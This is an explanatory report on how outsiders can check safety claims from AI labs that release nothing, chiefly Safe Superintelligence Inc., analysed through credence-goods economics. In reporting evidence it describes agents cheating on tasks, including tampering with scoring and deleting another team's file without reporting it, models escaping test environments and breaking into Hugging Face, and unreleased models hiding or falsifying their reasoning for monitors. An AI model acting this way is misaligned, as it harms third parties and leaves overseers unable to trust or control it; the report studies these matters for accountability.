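# How outsiders can verify safety claims from AI labs that release no products and publish little

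## Which labs ask to be trusted on safety without products or papers?

Companies that develop advanced AI make safety claims about how their models behave, what precautions they take, and how carefully they will build more powerful systems. Investors, regulators and the public can check some of these claims themselves for most developers, because anyone can pay to use the models and read the published research. At least one very well-funded developer offers neither. In this report, a "lab without releases" is a developer of advanced AI that has offered no model or product to outsiders and has published little or no research. Such a lab's safety claims may be true, but outsiders have almost nothing to test them against.

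### Safe Superintelligence Inc.

The clearest case is Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI). Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, started it in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. SSI aims to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses human intellect in nearly every field. It planned to get there in what it calls a "straight shot", with no products along the way. Gross left for Meta a year later, and Sutskever then became chief executive and Levy president.

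Safe Superintelligence's public statements about safety fit on one screen. In August 2025, the company's website described its "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence" and said it would advance capabilities as fast as possible "while making sure our safety always remains ahead". It also said the company's business model insulates safety, security and progress from short-term commercial pressures. The statement doesn't include a measure of safety, a description of a method or a test result.

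SSI employs roughly 50 people in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv, and sources disagree on how much money it has raised. FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?*, a forecaster's profile of the company, counts about $8 billion from three rounds: $1 billion in September 2024, $2 billion in April 2025 at a valuation of $32 billion, and $5 billion from the chipmaker Nvidia in July 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) gave more than $7 billion, and Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) gave $7 billion a month later. FutureSearch also found company profiles with totals of $3 billion and $6 billion, and one of $14.1 billion that it calls fabricated. The $8 billion total is the best of these because readers can follow the addition, but the size of Nvidia's investment is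 uncertain. Globes put it at "about" $5 billion, and the first press reports said only that it was several billion.

SSI had shown the public nothing for that money by 25 November 2026, twenty-nine months after its founding. FutureSearch lists no model, product or paper from the company, and a launch rumoured for August did not happen. FutureSearch gives SSI a 3% chance of releasing or announcing anything before the end of 2026, and a 40% chance of still having shown nothing by the end of 2028. These are one forecaster's judgements, and Sutskever hinted otherwise in a July 2026 interview, when he said that even a straight shot to superintelligence would involve gradual release.

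SSI is one of a wave of billion-dollar startups, sometimes called neolabs, whose founders left the big AI companies. FutureSearch compares six of them and ranks SSI as the strongest challenger to the established labs but the least likely to produce anything outsiders can observe over the next few years. SSI is the documented example of a lab without releases, but the ranking concerns future output, so it doesn't show whether any of the other five has also released nothing so far.

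### What outsiders usually have to go on

Outsiders can test a model once it is released. On 1 December 2026, for example, the AI security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. The tracker holds reports on 78 models and results from 17 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. Gray Swan writes the tasks itself and keeps them private so that they do not end up in the training data for future models. Since September 2024, it has also run 19 public competitions, with more than $1 million in prizes, in which volunteers tried to break the safeguards of 147 models.

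One of the benchmarks measures how often AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision, cheat to complete ordinary work. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), testers run each model through 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments and repeat every variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring program and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one run, an agent assigned to free up space in a shared store of software files deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

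InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports a comparison of how often 20 models cheated. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Grok 4.7 in 50.9%. Rates also varied widely among models from the same company. Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Knowing which company had built a model, and what that company thinks about safety, would therefore have been a poor guide to how often the model cheated.

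These tests are limited because twenty-five scenarios are a small sample of the work people give to agents, and one firm chose them all. But other testers can choose differently. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also measured cheating by models it did not build. For its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI had an automated monitor read each model's full sequence of reasoning and actions and flag any step that broke the rules of the task. The researchers checked the monitor against cases they had found by hand, and they treat their results as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. Two groups with different methods can therefore catch each other's mistakes if both have access to the model, but neither has access to anything SSI has made.

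Outsiders can also check safety claims through published research. A paper that describes its method lets other scientists repeat the experiment, or find flaws in it, without the author's permission. In August 2026, for instance, Anthropic published a study that found that models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways. Any group that trains its own models can look for the same effect. If SSI has discovered something comparable, or a way to prevent it, no other lab can confirm or use the discovery.

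Developers usually publish a system card with a new model, describing the safety tests they ran and the results. The developer chooses and grades these tests, so the card is weaker evidence than it looks. InternetUA notes that most public data on the safety of AI models still come from developers' own evaluations. A system card becomes useful as evidence when the model is on sale, because outsiders can then run similar tests and check the reported results, and a developer who expects this has a reason to be careful. SSI has released no model and published no system card.

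Customers also give outsiders evidence of how a lab's models behave. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* is a searchable collection of 3,607 complaints about misbehaving AI agents, gathered from public posts and sorted with an AI classifier. It classes 622 of the complaints as destructive actions and rates 121 as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. Nobody has verified the individual stories, and people post about failures more readily than about uneventful use, so the collection can't show how often agents go wrong. But it covers thousands of people using agents for purposes that no tester would have thought of. SSI has no customers, so if it has a working model, the people who have seen it misbehave are mostly its own staff.

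Incident reports are the last of the usual sources. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed within about a week of each other that some of their models had escaped from test environments and got into real computer systems without permission. Both said they were pausing some evaluations while they added monitoring and safeguards (Fortune, 2026). In one case, a group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company whose site hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. SSI has published no incident report. It may have avoided accidents, had one and not reported it, or not yet built anything capable of causing one.

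### Labs with products have the same problem

Every developer has models it has not released, and its strongest model is usually one of them, so the problem is not limited to one secretive startup.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard account of why an AI company might keep its best models to itself. It defines internal deployment as making an AI system available for use only within the organisation that developed it. Stix and colleagues argue that researchers are an AI company's scarcest and most expensive labour, so a very capable model that can do some of their work is worth most inside the company, where it helps to build the next model. The leading company can then extend its lead. It also gains by hiding its progress from rivals, which is a reason to sell less of its best work. Stix and colleagues expected that some systems would only ever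 be used internally. They added that such systems might run with fewer safeguards and wider permissions than the versions on sale, but conceded that there was no public evidence either way about how carefully companies check them.

They wrote that in April 2025, and by August 2026 a model fitted the description. Anthropic disclosed that its staff were heavily using an unreleased system, which it called Model 2, for coding, agent work and generating data. It reported a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks and had no plans to offer the model to anyone else, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Outsiders know that Model 2 exists, and roughly what it is for, because Anthropic chose to tell them, but they cannot test it.

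*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 24 November, reported that both companies have models far more powerful than any they have released, and that many employees no longer believe these can be released safely. Mills's sources said the models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests, and that some of the most advanced had concealed their reasoning or written a misleading version of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, and whether to train new ones at all.

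Mills's report is good evidence that people close to the models are worried, but much weaker evidence about the models themselves, and outsiders have no way to get better evidence. She spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates, which is a lot for a story of this kind, and the two companies did not dispute her description of the models in the replies she quotes. But her sources are anonymous and she published no test results, so readers cannot tell how bad "difficult to control" is, or whether all of the sources had the same models in mind.

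Mills also mentions that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem that had been open for more than 150 years. Mathematicians can check a proof line by line without knowing anything about the system that wrote it, so a lab can show that a hidden model is highly capable. It has no comparable way to show that the model is safe, because no single output can establish how the model behaves across all the situations it might meet, including those that appear to be unmonitored.

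An unreleased model can also endanger people outside the lab. According to Mills, unreleased models caused some of the industry's worst incidents, including the Hugging Face break-in.

Unlike SSI, its larger rivals OpenAI and Anthropic have a public history of released models, papers and admitted accidents, which gives outsiders some idea of how the companies work. Outsiders can infer only loosely from that history what the next model will be like, as the spread among Google's scores suggests, but it is more than anyone has for SSI. For any company's strongest unreleased models, outsiders have to rely on what the developer and its staff choose to disclose.

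### Three kinds of safety claim

Whether an outsider can check a safety claim depends a good deal on what the claim is about. Some claims are about how a model behaves, some are about the lab's precautions, and some are about what the lab will do or build later.

SSI has made no public claim about how its models behave. If it announced, for example, that its newest model had never tried to evade its monitors in ten thousand test runs, the claim would concern a specific model that already exists. Someone with access to that model could test the claim, much as Gray Swan tests for cheating. The tester would still have to confirm that the model being tested was the one SSI's staff use. A capable model might also behave well because it has recognised the test. Mills's sources described models that put on good behaviour for their monitors, and a clean record from such a model is weaker evidence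 than it seems.

SSI makes a claim about precautions when it says that its business model shields safety from short-term commercial pressure. Testing a model would not verify this claim. The evidence lies in investment contracts, voting rights, and who can order a launch over the research staff's objections. Little of that evidence is public. Globes reported in August 2026 that some of SSI's investors were thought to be pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product, but it did not say who thought so. Even if the report is right, it does not refute SSI's claim, since a company can be under pressure and have arrangements that let it resist.

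SSI's central promise, that safety will always remain ahead of capabilities, is mainly about the future, so no inspection today could confirm it. For now, outsiders can check only whether anything binds the company to that promise and what consequences it would face for breaking it. SSI began by ruling out interim releases, but two years later its chief executive was talking about gradual release. Gradual release may well be wiser, but the change shows that the original plan did little to bind the company.

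In practice, one statement can mix these kinds of claim. SSI's promise says "always", which includes today, so it also implies that the company's present precautions are sufficient for whatever it has already built. Outsiders could in principle inspect that part. They need to separate the parts of a claim like this before they can sensibly ask for evidence. The replies that Anthropic and OpenAI gave to Mills can be separated in the same way. OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements, which are a precaution. Anthropic's said that the company had delayed training a recent model to allow for more security, which is also a precaution, and that it may slow down or hold back in future. Neither quoted reply makes any claim about how the unreleased models behave, which was the employees' complaint.

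## What is a credence good, and does a safety claim count as one?

Economists who study what buyers know about quality usually start by asking when they learn it. Phillip Nelson drew the first distinction in 1970. As he restated it in *Advertising as Information* (1974), a buyer can judge a search quality, such as the style of a dress, before paying, but learns an experience quality, such as the taste of a brand of canned tuna, only by using the product. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after receiving them. Repair work is a typical example. A driver whose car runs again after a mechanic replaces the engine cannot tell whether adding oil would have been enough.

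Even a failure may not show whether the seller did the job properly. In *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts*, Winand Emons points out that a wisdom tooth can start to hurt even if it was sound at the last check-up, so a toothache doesn't prove the dentist neglected anything.

*The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) describes two slightly different ways economists use the term "credence good". In the first, buyers don't know what they need but do notice whether the problem has gone away. In the second, buyers know exactly what they want but can't tell whether they got it. Dolphin-safe tuna is an example of the second, because buyers can't tell from the taste whether the boats spared dolphins.

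The safety work behind a safety claim is a credence good in both senses, though the claim itself is not a good because nobody buys it. This work corresponds to the mechanic's repair and consists of the testing, training methods and precautions that the lab describes as adequate. The public wants a system that will not cause harm but cannot see whether a lab is building one. It also doesn't know how much safety work a given system needs. Most of the economics concerns the mechanic's kind of problem, so applying it to safety work takes some care.

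### Why unobservable quality drives out good sellers

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) makes the classic argument about hidden quality, using second-hand cars. Owners know how good their cars are and buyers don't, so good and bad cars have to sell at the same price. Suppose quality runs evenly from 0 to 2, and a car is worth its quality to its owner and one and a half times as much to a buyer. Every car ought to be sold, since buyers value it more than its owner does. But at a price of 1, only owners whose cars are worth 1 or less will sell. The average car on offer then has a quality of 0.5, which is worth 0.75 to a buyer, who won't pay 1 for it. If the price falls to 0.75, the best of the remaining cars leave the market and the average drops again. The same thing happens at any price, so in the end no cars are sold.

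Akerlof counted the loss of honest trade as a major cost of dishonesty, in addition to what cheated buyers lose. He also noticed that when buyers judge by an average, the reward for one seller's good quality goes mostly to the whole group of sellers. Both points apply fairly directly to AI labs. Investors who cannot tell a careful lab from a careless one will offer both the same terms, so the careful lab has to pay for its precautions without getting any extra money.

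Akerlof's cars have a fixed quality, though, and someone who buys a bad one soon finds out. A lab chooses how much safety work to do, and it may be years before outsiders learn how much it did.

### When honesty pays

*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) presents the standard model of a seller who makes that choice, and uses it to explain why earlier theories of credence goods reached such different conclusions. In the model, a customer has a problem that may be minor or major. An expert seller diagnoses it and then supplies either a cheap service, which fixes only minor problems, or a thorough one, which fixes both.

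The seller of a credence good can cheat in three ways. Undertreatment means supplying the cheap service when the customer needs the thorough one. Overtreatment means supplying the thorough service when the cheap one would do. Overcharging means supplying the cheap service and billing for the thorough one. In AI, outsiders rarely worry about overtreatment, which would be doing more safety work than the system requires. Undertreatment would be doing less than it requires, and overcharging would be taking credit and money for safety work the lab hasn't done.

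Dulleck and Kerschbamer prove that honesty is profitable for sellers if customers are all alike, customers must buy treatment from the seller who diagnosed their problem, and at least one of two safeguards is in place. One safeguard is liability, a rule that prevents the seller from providing the cheap service when the customer needs the thorough one. The other is observable input, which they call "verifiability". Customers can see and prove which service they received, but not whether they needed it. For example, a mechanic makes the input observable by handing over the broken part.

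To see how the safeguards work, suppose a sufficient service is worth 100 to the customer and an insufficient one is worth nothing. The cheap service costs the seller 10 and the thorough one costs 60. Half of all cases need the thorough one, and diagnosis is free. An honest seller would spend an average of 35 per case, leaving a gain of 65 for the seller and customer to share.

With neither safeguard, the seller always supplies the cheap service and bills for the thorough one. This saves her 50 on every major problem, and nobody can prove she did it. Customers expect this and know the service will work half the time, so they will pay up to 50 for it. A seller without rivals charges 50 and keeps 40, while competing sellers would drive the price down to 10. Either way, the average gain is 40, which is 25 less than it would be without undertreatment.

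The market in this example survives only because the cheap service is often good enough. If more than nine in ten cases were major, the cheap service would be worth less than the 10 it costs, and trade would stop, even though the thorough service would still cost 60 and be worth 100. People who think nearly every very capable AI system will need thorough safety work are in effect describing this second situation.

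If the seller is liable but customers cannot see which service they got, she has to do the thorough job on major problems. On minor ones she does the cheap job, because doing more would add 50 to her costs and nothing to her income. Customers know she would still like to bill everyone at the higher of her two prices, so in practice she charges a single flat price. Competing sellers charge 35, and a seller without rivals charges 100. Either way, every customer gets a sufficient service at the lowest cost, and customers and sellers together get the full gain of 65.

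When input is observable, the seller's honesty depends on her prices. She can't bill for a service she didn't perform, but she can still perform the wrong one, and she will choose whichever has the higher mark-up (price minus cost). Suppose the cheap service costs her 10 and the thorough one costs her 60. If she charges 20 and 65, her mark-ups are 10 and 5, so she always recommends the cheap service. If she charges 15 and 80, they are 5 and 20, so she always recommends the thorough one. If she charges 15 and 65, both are 5, so she gains nothing by lying, and the model assumes that she tells the truth.

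Honesty is more profitable because customers can work all this out from the seller's prices. A seller without rivals who sets equal mark-ups can charge 75 and 125. These prices average 100, so customers accept them if they have agreed beforehand to go through with the treatment, and she earns 65 per case. Either kind of dishonest price list would earn her at most 40. Under competition, the mark-ups fall to zero and the prices are 10 and 60.

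The condition that ties customers to one seller affects cost more than safety. Suppose sellers are liable, the input is hidden, and a second diagnosis costs less than 25. The flat price of 35 overcharges people with minor problems to subsidise people with major ones, so a rival can offer to fix only minor problems for 10 and send everyone else away. Customers with major problems then pay for two diagnoses, which wastes money, but everyone still gets a sufficient service.

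Customers may also be able to pay to verify a seller's recommendation. *Trust, but Verify* (Kim, 2025) models this choice and finds that customers do best when the cost of verification is moderate. They gain nothing from the trade if verification is prohibitively expensive. They also gain nothing if it is free, because in that case the seller captures the whole benefit. Verifying SSI's safety work is currently prohibitively expensive for outsiders.

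### What happened when people played the game

In the 2006 model the two safeguards are equally good. Dulleck and colleagues tested this in a laboratory with 936 undergraduates, who played buyers and sellers for real money. They created sixteen versions of the market by switching four conditions on and off independently: liability, observable input, reputation (buyers could recognise sellers they had met before) and competition (buyers could choose among four sellers). Groups of four buyers and four sellers played for sixteen rounds. A sufficient service was worth 10 points and an insufficient one nothing. The thorough service cost 6 points and the other cost 2, and half the cases needed the thorough one. Anyone who didn't trade received 1.6 points for the round. With these numbers, the market should have collapsed when all four conditions were absent, and either safeguard alone should have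 made it work perfectly.

The table gives the result of adding each condition, on its own, to a market that had none of them.

| Added to the bare market | Buyers who traded | Undertreatment when buyers needed the thorough service | Share of possible gains achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45% | 53% | 18% |
| Observable input | 50% | 60% | 16% |
| Reputation | 63% | 56% | 27% |
| Competition | 73% | 73% | 13% |
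| Liability | 82% | impossible | 84% |

Liability had the predicted effect. Making the input observable had no detectable effect, partly because of the prices sellers chose. They posted equal mark-ups only about 4% of the time, and in about 95% of cases their prices made undertreatment more profitable. Equal mark-ups didn't work well even when sellers used them, since 40% of the buyers who needed only the cheap service got the thorough one.

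Dulleck and colleagues think that sellers cared about how their earnings compared with the buyer's. At prices of 4 and 8, for instance, a seller earned 2 points whichever service she supplied, while the buyer earned 6 points from the cheap service if it was sufficient and only 2 from the thorough one. A seller who disliked earning less than the buyer could make their earnings equal, without losing any points herself, by supplying the thorough service to someone who didn't need it. This explanation is reasonable, and it is awkward for any scheme that relies on sellers being honest once they have nothing to gain by lying.

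Reputation brought in more buyers but did not improve the treatment they received. Overcharging fell from 88% to 62%, but undertreatment barely changed, and Dulleck and colleagues suggest that buyers may have become too trusting. The test was narrow, because buyers knew only about their own past dealings. Reputation looked more useful when combined with other conditions. Undertreatment was 60% when buyers could only see the input, and 36% when they could also recognise sellers and choose among them. Competition alone mainly lowered prices, by about two points.

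Two other details of the experiment bear on AI labs. In the bare market, 27% of sellers supplied the right service in all sixteen rounds, though only their own scruples made them do so. Liability in this experiment meant that the rules prevented sellers from supplying too little, so the result is strong evidence for making undertreatment impossible and much weaker evidence for letting victims claim damages afterwards. Dulleck and Kerschbamer had already explained why real liability falls short of the ideal. A repaired car can break down later for unrelated reasons, a court may be unable to tell whether a treatment worked, and some illnesses have no sufficient treatment.

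### AI products as credence goods

Economists have begun to apply these ideas to AI. *AI as a Credence Good* (Zhang, Li and Bao, 2026) starts from an experiment by Biermann and colleagues, in which people could regard an algorithm's advice as a credence good even after using it repeatedly. The paper then examines how competition affects reliability when users cannot easily recognise it.

In their model, two companies each decide whether to sell an ordinary AI system or a more reliable one, which is slower and costs more to build and run. A company with the reliable system can pay for certification. The certificate is always truthful, but only some users can understand it. Spending more on certification raises that share, though each further increase costs more. Suppose reliability is worth 10 to every user and the extra waiting lowers the system's value to each of them by 2. The reliable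 system is then worth 8 more than the ordinary one. But every user notices the delay, while only those who understand the certificate recognize the reliability. If 30% understand it, the average user values the reliable system at only 1 more than the ordinary one (30% of 10, minus 2), and at 20% the advantage disappears.

The result can be what Zhang and colleagues call a "quality trap". For some development costs, neither company builds the reliable system, although society would be better off if one did. Clearer certificates help by increasing the number of users who reward quality. Liability makes the unreliable system more expensive to sell, so it works even if no user understands the certificates. In the model, it always makes the low-quality outcome harder to sustain.

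This paper is theoretical, has no data, and concerns products on sale. Its companies invest in reliability to win customers from each other, which a lab that releases no products cannot do. But the difficulty of reading certificates applies to such a lab too. An honest technical audit would barely change the lab's incentives if investors and officials could not interpret it. The assumption that certificates are truthful is generous, since certifiers have incentives of their own.

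### How well the model fits a lab without releases

A lab without releases resembles the seller with neither safeguard. Outsiders can't see which safety work it does, and while nothing has gone wrong, little makes insufficient work unprofitable. The model predicts that such a seller will do cheap work and describe it as thorough. This prediction is about incentives and isn't evidence that SSI is skimping. SSI's founders may well belong with the quarter or so of sellers who behaved properly throughout the experiment. Dulleck and Kerschbamer suggest that professional conscience can partly substitute for liability in individual doctors, but they don't expect the same from profit-seeking institutions.

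The economic model of credence goods fits AI labs worst on diagnosis. In that model, the seller always knows what the customer needs, and the thorough service always works. A lab may not know whether its own AI model is aligned, meaning whether the AI reliably pursues the goals its developers intended. Some unreleased AI models have reportedly written misleading accounts of their reasoning for the people monitoring them, which makes diagnosis harder. There may also be no method yet that is sufficient to align an AI model. Dulleck and Kerschbamer set aside differences in experts' skill and the possibility that an expert skimps on the diagnosis itself.

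Despite this difference, the lab still has an incentive to undertreat, and it can also save money by not looking very hard for problems. But the reassuring half of the theory no longer holds, because even a completely honest lab can undertreat by mistake. An outsider who is sure that Sutskever is sincere has therefore answered only part of the question.

Liability still has some influence on a lab that is unsure, because the lab must pay if it guesses wrong. In the worked example, suppose the seller must pay 100 whenever her service fails. The thorough service costs her 50 more than the cheap one, so she will choose it whenever she thinks the chance of a major problem is above 50%. If a failure would cost her 5,000, she will choose it whenever she thinks the chance is above 1%. Although this might look like overtreatment in an ordinary credence-goods market, most people would want it from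 a lab whose mistakes could be very harmful, provided the lab could actually pay and some form of the thorough service existed.

The people an AI system harms may not be its buyers, and this changes the model's predictions more than anything else. In the model, customers suffer from undertreatment themselves, so they avoid sellers whose prices reward cheating. Suppose instead that the customer gets the full 100 from either service, and a stranger bears the loss whenever the cheap one is insufficient. Customers will then prefer a seller who openly offers the cheap service at 10, and competition will push other sellers to do the same. Observable input therefore protects the strangers only if they, or a regulator acting for them, can also see it and act on it. Liability remains more effective, because it changes the seller's costs whether or not the customer cares, but the strangers need to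 be able to claim. Investors in an AI lab fall between the customers who bear the harm and those who bear none, because a disaster could wipe out their stake but do far more harm to everyone else.

Failures may also be rare, late or irreversible. In the experiment, a buyer who had received too little saw the loss on the screen in the same round. Buyers traded in 32% of the rounds that followed such a loss, compared with 57% of those that followed a sufficient service, and Dulleck and colleagues still describe the learning as slow. A lab might do too little for years before a more capable model or an unusual situation exposed the weakness. Until then, careful and careless labs would have the same clean record, so the pressure towards undertreatment would persist and buyers would learn little. After a failure, the lab can say that it took every precaution known at the time, which is Emons's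 toothache problem.

Compensation cannot undo an irreversible harm, and the company may not have the money to pay it. The liability that worked so well in the laboratory stopped the seller in advance, as a licence requirement or a veto would, so it is a better model for such harms than a court case. But the software that enforced it had exact information about what each buyer needed, and no regulator has comparable information about an advanced AI system.

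Finally, a lab that releases no products has no customers and no price list, so the result about equal mark-ups does not apply. SSI's investors paid in advance, and nothing public suggests that the amount depends on how much safety work the company does. In the worked example, a flat price led to honest service only because liability had already ruled out undertreatment. SSI appears to have the flat payment without the liability. Later funding rounds could reward good safety work, but only to the extent that investors can see it.

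SSI argues, by contrast, that having no products frees it from short-term commercial pressure to cut corners. The argument has some merit, because the seller in the model cheats to save money on each job, and a company with billions in hand and no launch date has less need to do that. But SSI is short of researchers' time and computing power, and it can't use whatever it devotes to safety to reach superintelligence before its rivals.

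Dulleck and Kerschbamer describe a special case, taken from Emons's later work, that shows what would strengthen the argument. A monopolist has no liability, and her customers cannot see what she does for them, but she stays honest because they can see how much capacity she has installed. She has already paid for enough to treat everybody properly, using it costs her nothing extra, and she can't use it for anything else. An AI lab could imitate her by setting aside staff and computing power for safety work where outsiders could see them. But researchers and chips can move to other projects within a day, so the lab would also have to bind itself, in a way outsiders could see, to keep them on safety work.

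## Do reputation, promises or silence tell outsiders anything?

Sellers whose work nobody can inspect often rely on their reputation. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, worked out when reputation is enough to keep a seller honest. The seller's price has to be far enough above her costs that she would lose more in future profits if her customers left than she could gain by cheating them now.

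In the earlier example, the thorough service costs the seller 60, and supplying the cheap one instead saves her 50. Suppose she serves one customer a year and every customer needs the thorough service. If customers find out within a year that she cheated and never hire her again, she loses the profit from every later year. At an interest rate of 10%, a profit of 5 a year for ever is worth 50 today, so she stays honest at any price above 65. The longer the cheating stays hidden, the more she gains from it and the later the loss comes. If it takes five years to come out, the price has to be about 91 to keep her honest. If it takes seven, the price has to be about 107, which is more than the 100 the service is worth to the customer, so no price that customers would accept can keep her honest.

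In Carl Shapiro's 1983 model, a new seller builds a reputation by doing good work for a while at the low price buyers pay to strangers. The higher price she charges later repays her for this. Without that higher price, she would do better to let her quality slip and keep selling on her reputation until she lost it.

Reputation puts little pressure on a lab that plans a single product. SSI has no customers who could leave, and outsiders may not learn for years whether its safety work was good enough. SSI would have future profits to lose if its product arrived and could sell for a long time, but most of the safety work has to happen before the first sale, and the worst kind of failure might leave no buyers to punish anyone. Buyers also need to know roughly what good work costs, and nobody knows what it would cost to make a superintelligence safe. Rasmusen and Perri (2001), in *Can High Prices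 Ensure Product Quality*, point out that Klein and Leffler's argument relies on buyers knowing this cost, because otherwise they can't tell whether a price is high enough to keep the seller honest.

### What the founder's record shows

SSI's reputation comes mostly from Sutskever. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) recounts that he co-authored the 2012 paper on AlexNet, an image-recognition system that helped start the boom in deep learning, before he co-founded OpenAI. This is good evidence that he can identify important research problems and solve them. The AlexNet work made his name partly because other scientists could check it.

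Sutskever's record is much weaker evidence about safety. He helped lead OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI far more capable than today's, but nobody has built a safe superintelligence, so no researcher has a record of success at it. His part in briefly removing Sam Altman as OpenAI's chief executive is hard to interpret, since he soon backed Altman's return. Carelessness at a lab could damage a famous founder's reputation, but only if someone found out about it.

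### Which promises are informative

Outsiders learn something from a promise only if a careless lab would lose more by making it than a careful lab would. Suppose a reputation for being careful is worth 10 to any lab, in cheaper funding and easier hiring. A lab loses nothing by publishing a mission statement, so both careful and careless labs publish one. Under a binding agreement that lets outside testers block a launch, a careful lab might lose 4 from delays, and a careless lab 15, because the testers would probably block its launch. Only the careful lab would sign. If every lab lost 4, they would all sign and outsiders would learn nothing.

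SSI gave up nothing by promising to keep safety ahead of capabilities, and the promise is so vague that outsiders would struggle to show that SSI had broken it.

Forgoing revenue does not by itself show that a lab is careful, although the expense makes it look like a better signal. Rasmusen and Perri describe sellers who spend conspicuously to show that they earn a good profit on high-quality work, and SSI's sacrifice may similarly show that its founders expect a very large reward later. But a careless lab that expected to reach superintelligence first would give up the same revenue for the same reward. Sutskever has also given a reason for having no products that is unrelated to safety. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that rivals use much of their computing power to run models for customers and need large staffs of engineers and salespeople, so SSI's research budget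 was closer to theirs than it seemed. When Patel asked how SSI would make money, Sutskever said that the answer would "reveal itself" and that SSI was concentrating on research.

A company's legal structure can be a good signal if it gives someone other than the management the power to stop a project. A careless lab has more reason than a careful one to avoid granting that power, because it would expect the power to be used. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven outside experts grade nine AI companies, describes gaps at even the big labs. It recommends that OpenAI remove its leaders' ability to override its Safety Advisory Group, and finds it unclear who at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment without the executives' agreement. SSI says that its investors and business model are "aligned" with its mission, but has not said who could stop a project.

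Many labs have published safety frameworks, which say what dangerous abilities the lab will test for and what it will do if it finds them. A framework tells outsiders more if the lab would be taking a risk by publishing limits it meant to ignore, but in practice that risk has been small. According to the index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models came near a danger threshold, and some of them have made pausing depend on what competitors do. The reviewers also found frameworks that lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. At xAI, they found no procedure that linked crossing a threshold to a decision about deployment.

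In the first half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the option of slowing or pausing the development of the most advanced AI, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. According to the index, every such offer depends on several well-resourced companies, in the US, China and elsewhere, stopping at the same time on identical and verifiable terms. Until that happens, the promise requires almost no sacrifice, so a careless lab can make it as easily as a careful one. An actual pause is better evidence because the lab gives something up immediately. OpenAI, for example, stopped using one system internally while it built new safeguards. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, the blogger Zvi praised the company both for doing this and for describing it in detail.

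The Future of Life Institute is not a neutral judge. As Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out, it has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, and several of its reviewers share that concern. This matters more for the grades than for the finding about pauses, because readers can check that finding by comparing the old and new versions of a published framework. They can't do that with SSI, which hasn't published one.

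### How safety ratings treat a lab that discloses nothing

The index uses public documents, test results and a survey that the institute sends to the companies. Five of the nine companies answered the 2026 survey, and they received the five highest scores, from Anthropic's C+ down to Z.ai's D-. The other four, Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, received the lowest. Companies that take less care may be less willing to answer questions, or the reviewers may have marked companies down for missing evidence. The institute says that it is hard to distinguish poor transparency from poor practice, and its *AI Safety Index* (2025) attributed the gap between the leaders and the rest partly to limited disclosure. The institute also has to assume that what companies report is true.

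Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the index penalises companies that let anyone download and inspect their models. The complaint has some merit, because an outsider can learn far more about Mistral's models than about SSI's. But Mistral also got an F in the category that includes test results for released models, so missing paperwork can't fully explain its last place.

SSI has no grade in the index, so someone who looks it up will find no warning. The institute mainly selects companies that have deployed very capable models, or that did so in the past and are still developing new ones. It therefore leaves out companies that release nothing, though a company that sells a model and explains nothing is likely to get an F.

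### Should outsiders treat silence as bad news?

Economists have an argument for treating silence as evidence. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed in 1981 that if sellers can prove how good their product is, and buyers know this, buyers should assume the worst about any seller who stays quiet. Economists call this unravelling.

Suppose five labs have safety scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and each can publish its true score or say nothing. If they all say nothing, outsiders treat each one as average, a 3. The labs with 4 and 5 then do better by publishing. The average of those still silent falls to 2, so the lab with 3 publishes too. That leaves an average of 1.5, so the lab with 2 publishes, and everyone can work out that the last silent lab has a 1.

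The argument depends on disclosure doing labs no harm. If publishing set each lab back by the equivalent of 1.25 points, for instance by giving secrets to competitors, the labs with 4 and 5 would still publish. The lab with 3 would not, because it would end up with 1.75 by publishing and 2 by staying silent. Outsiders would then be wrong to assume that a silent lab was the worst of the five.

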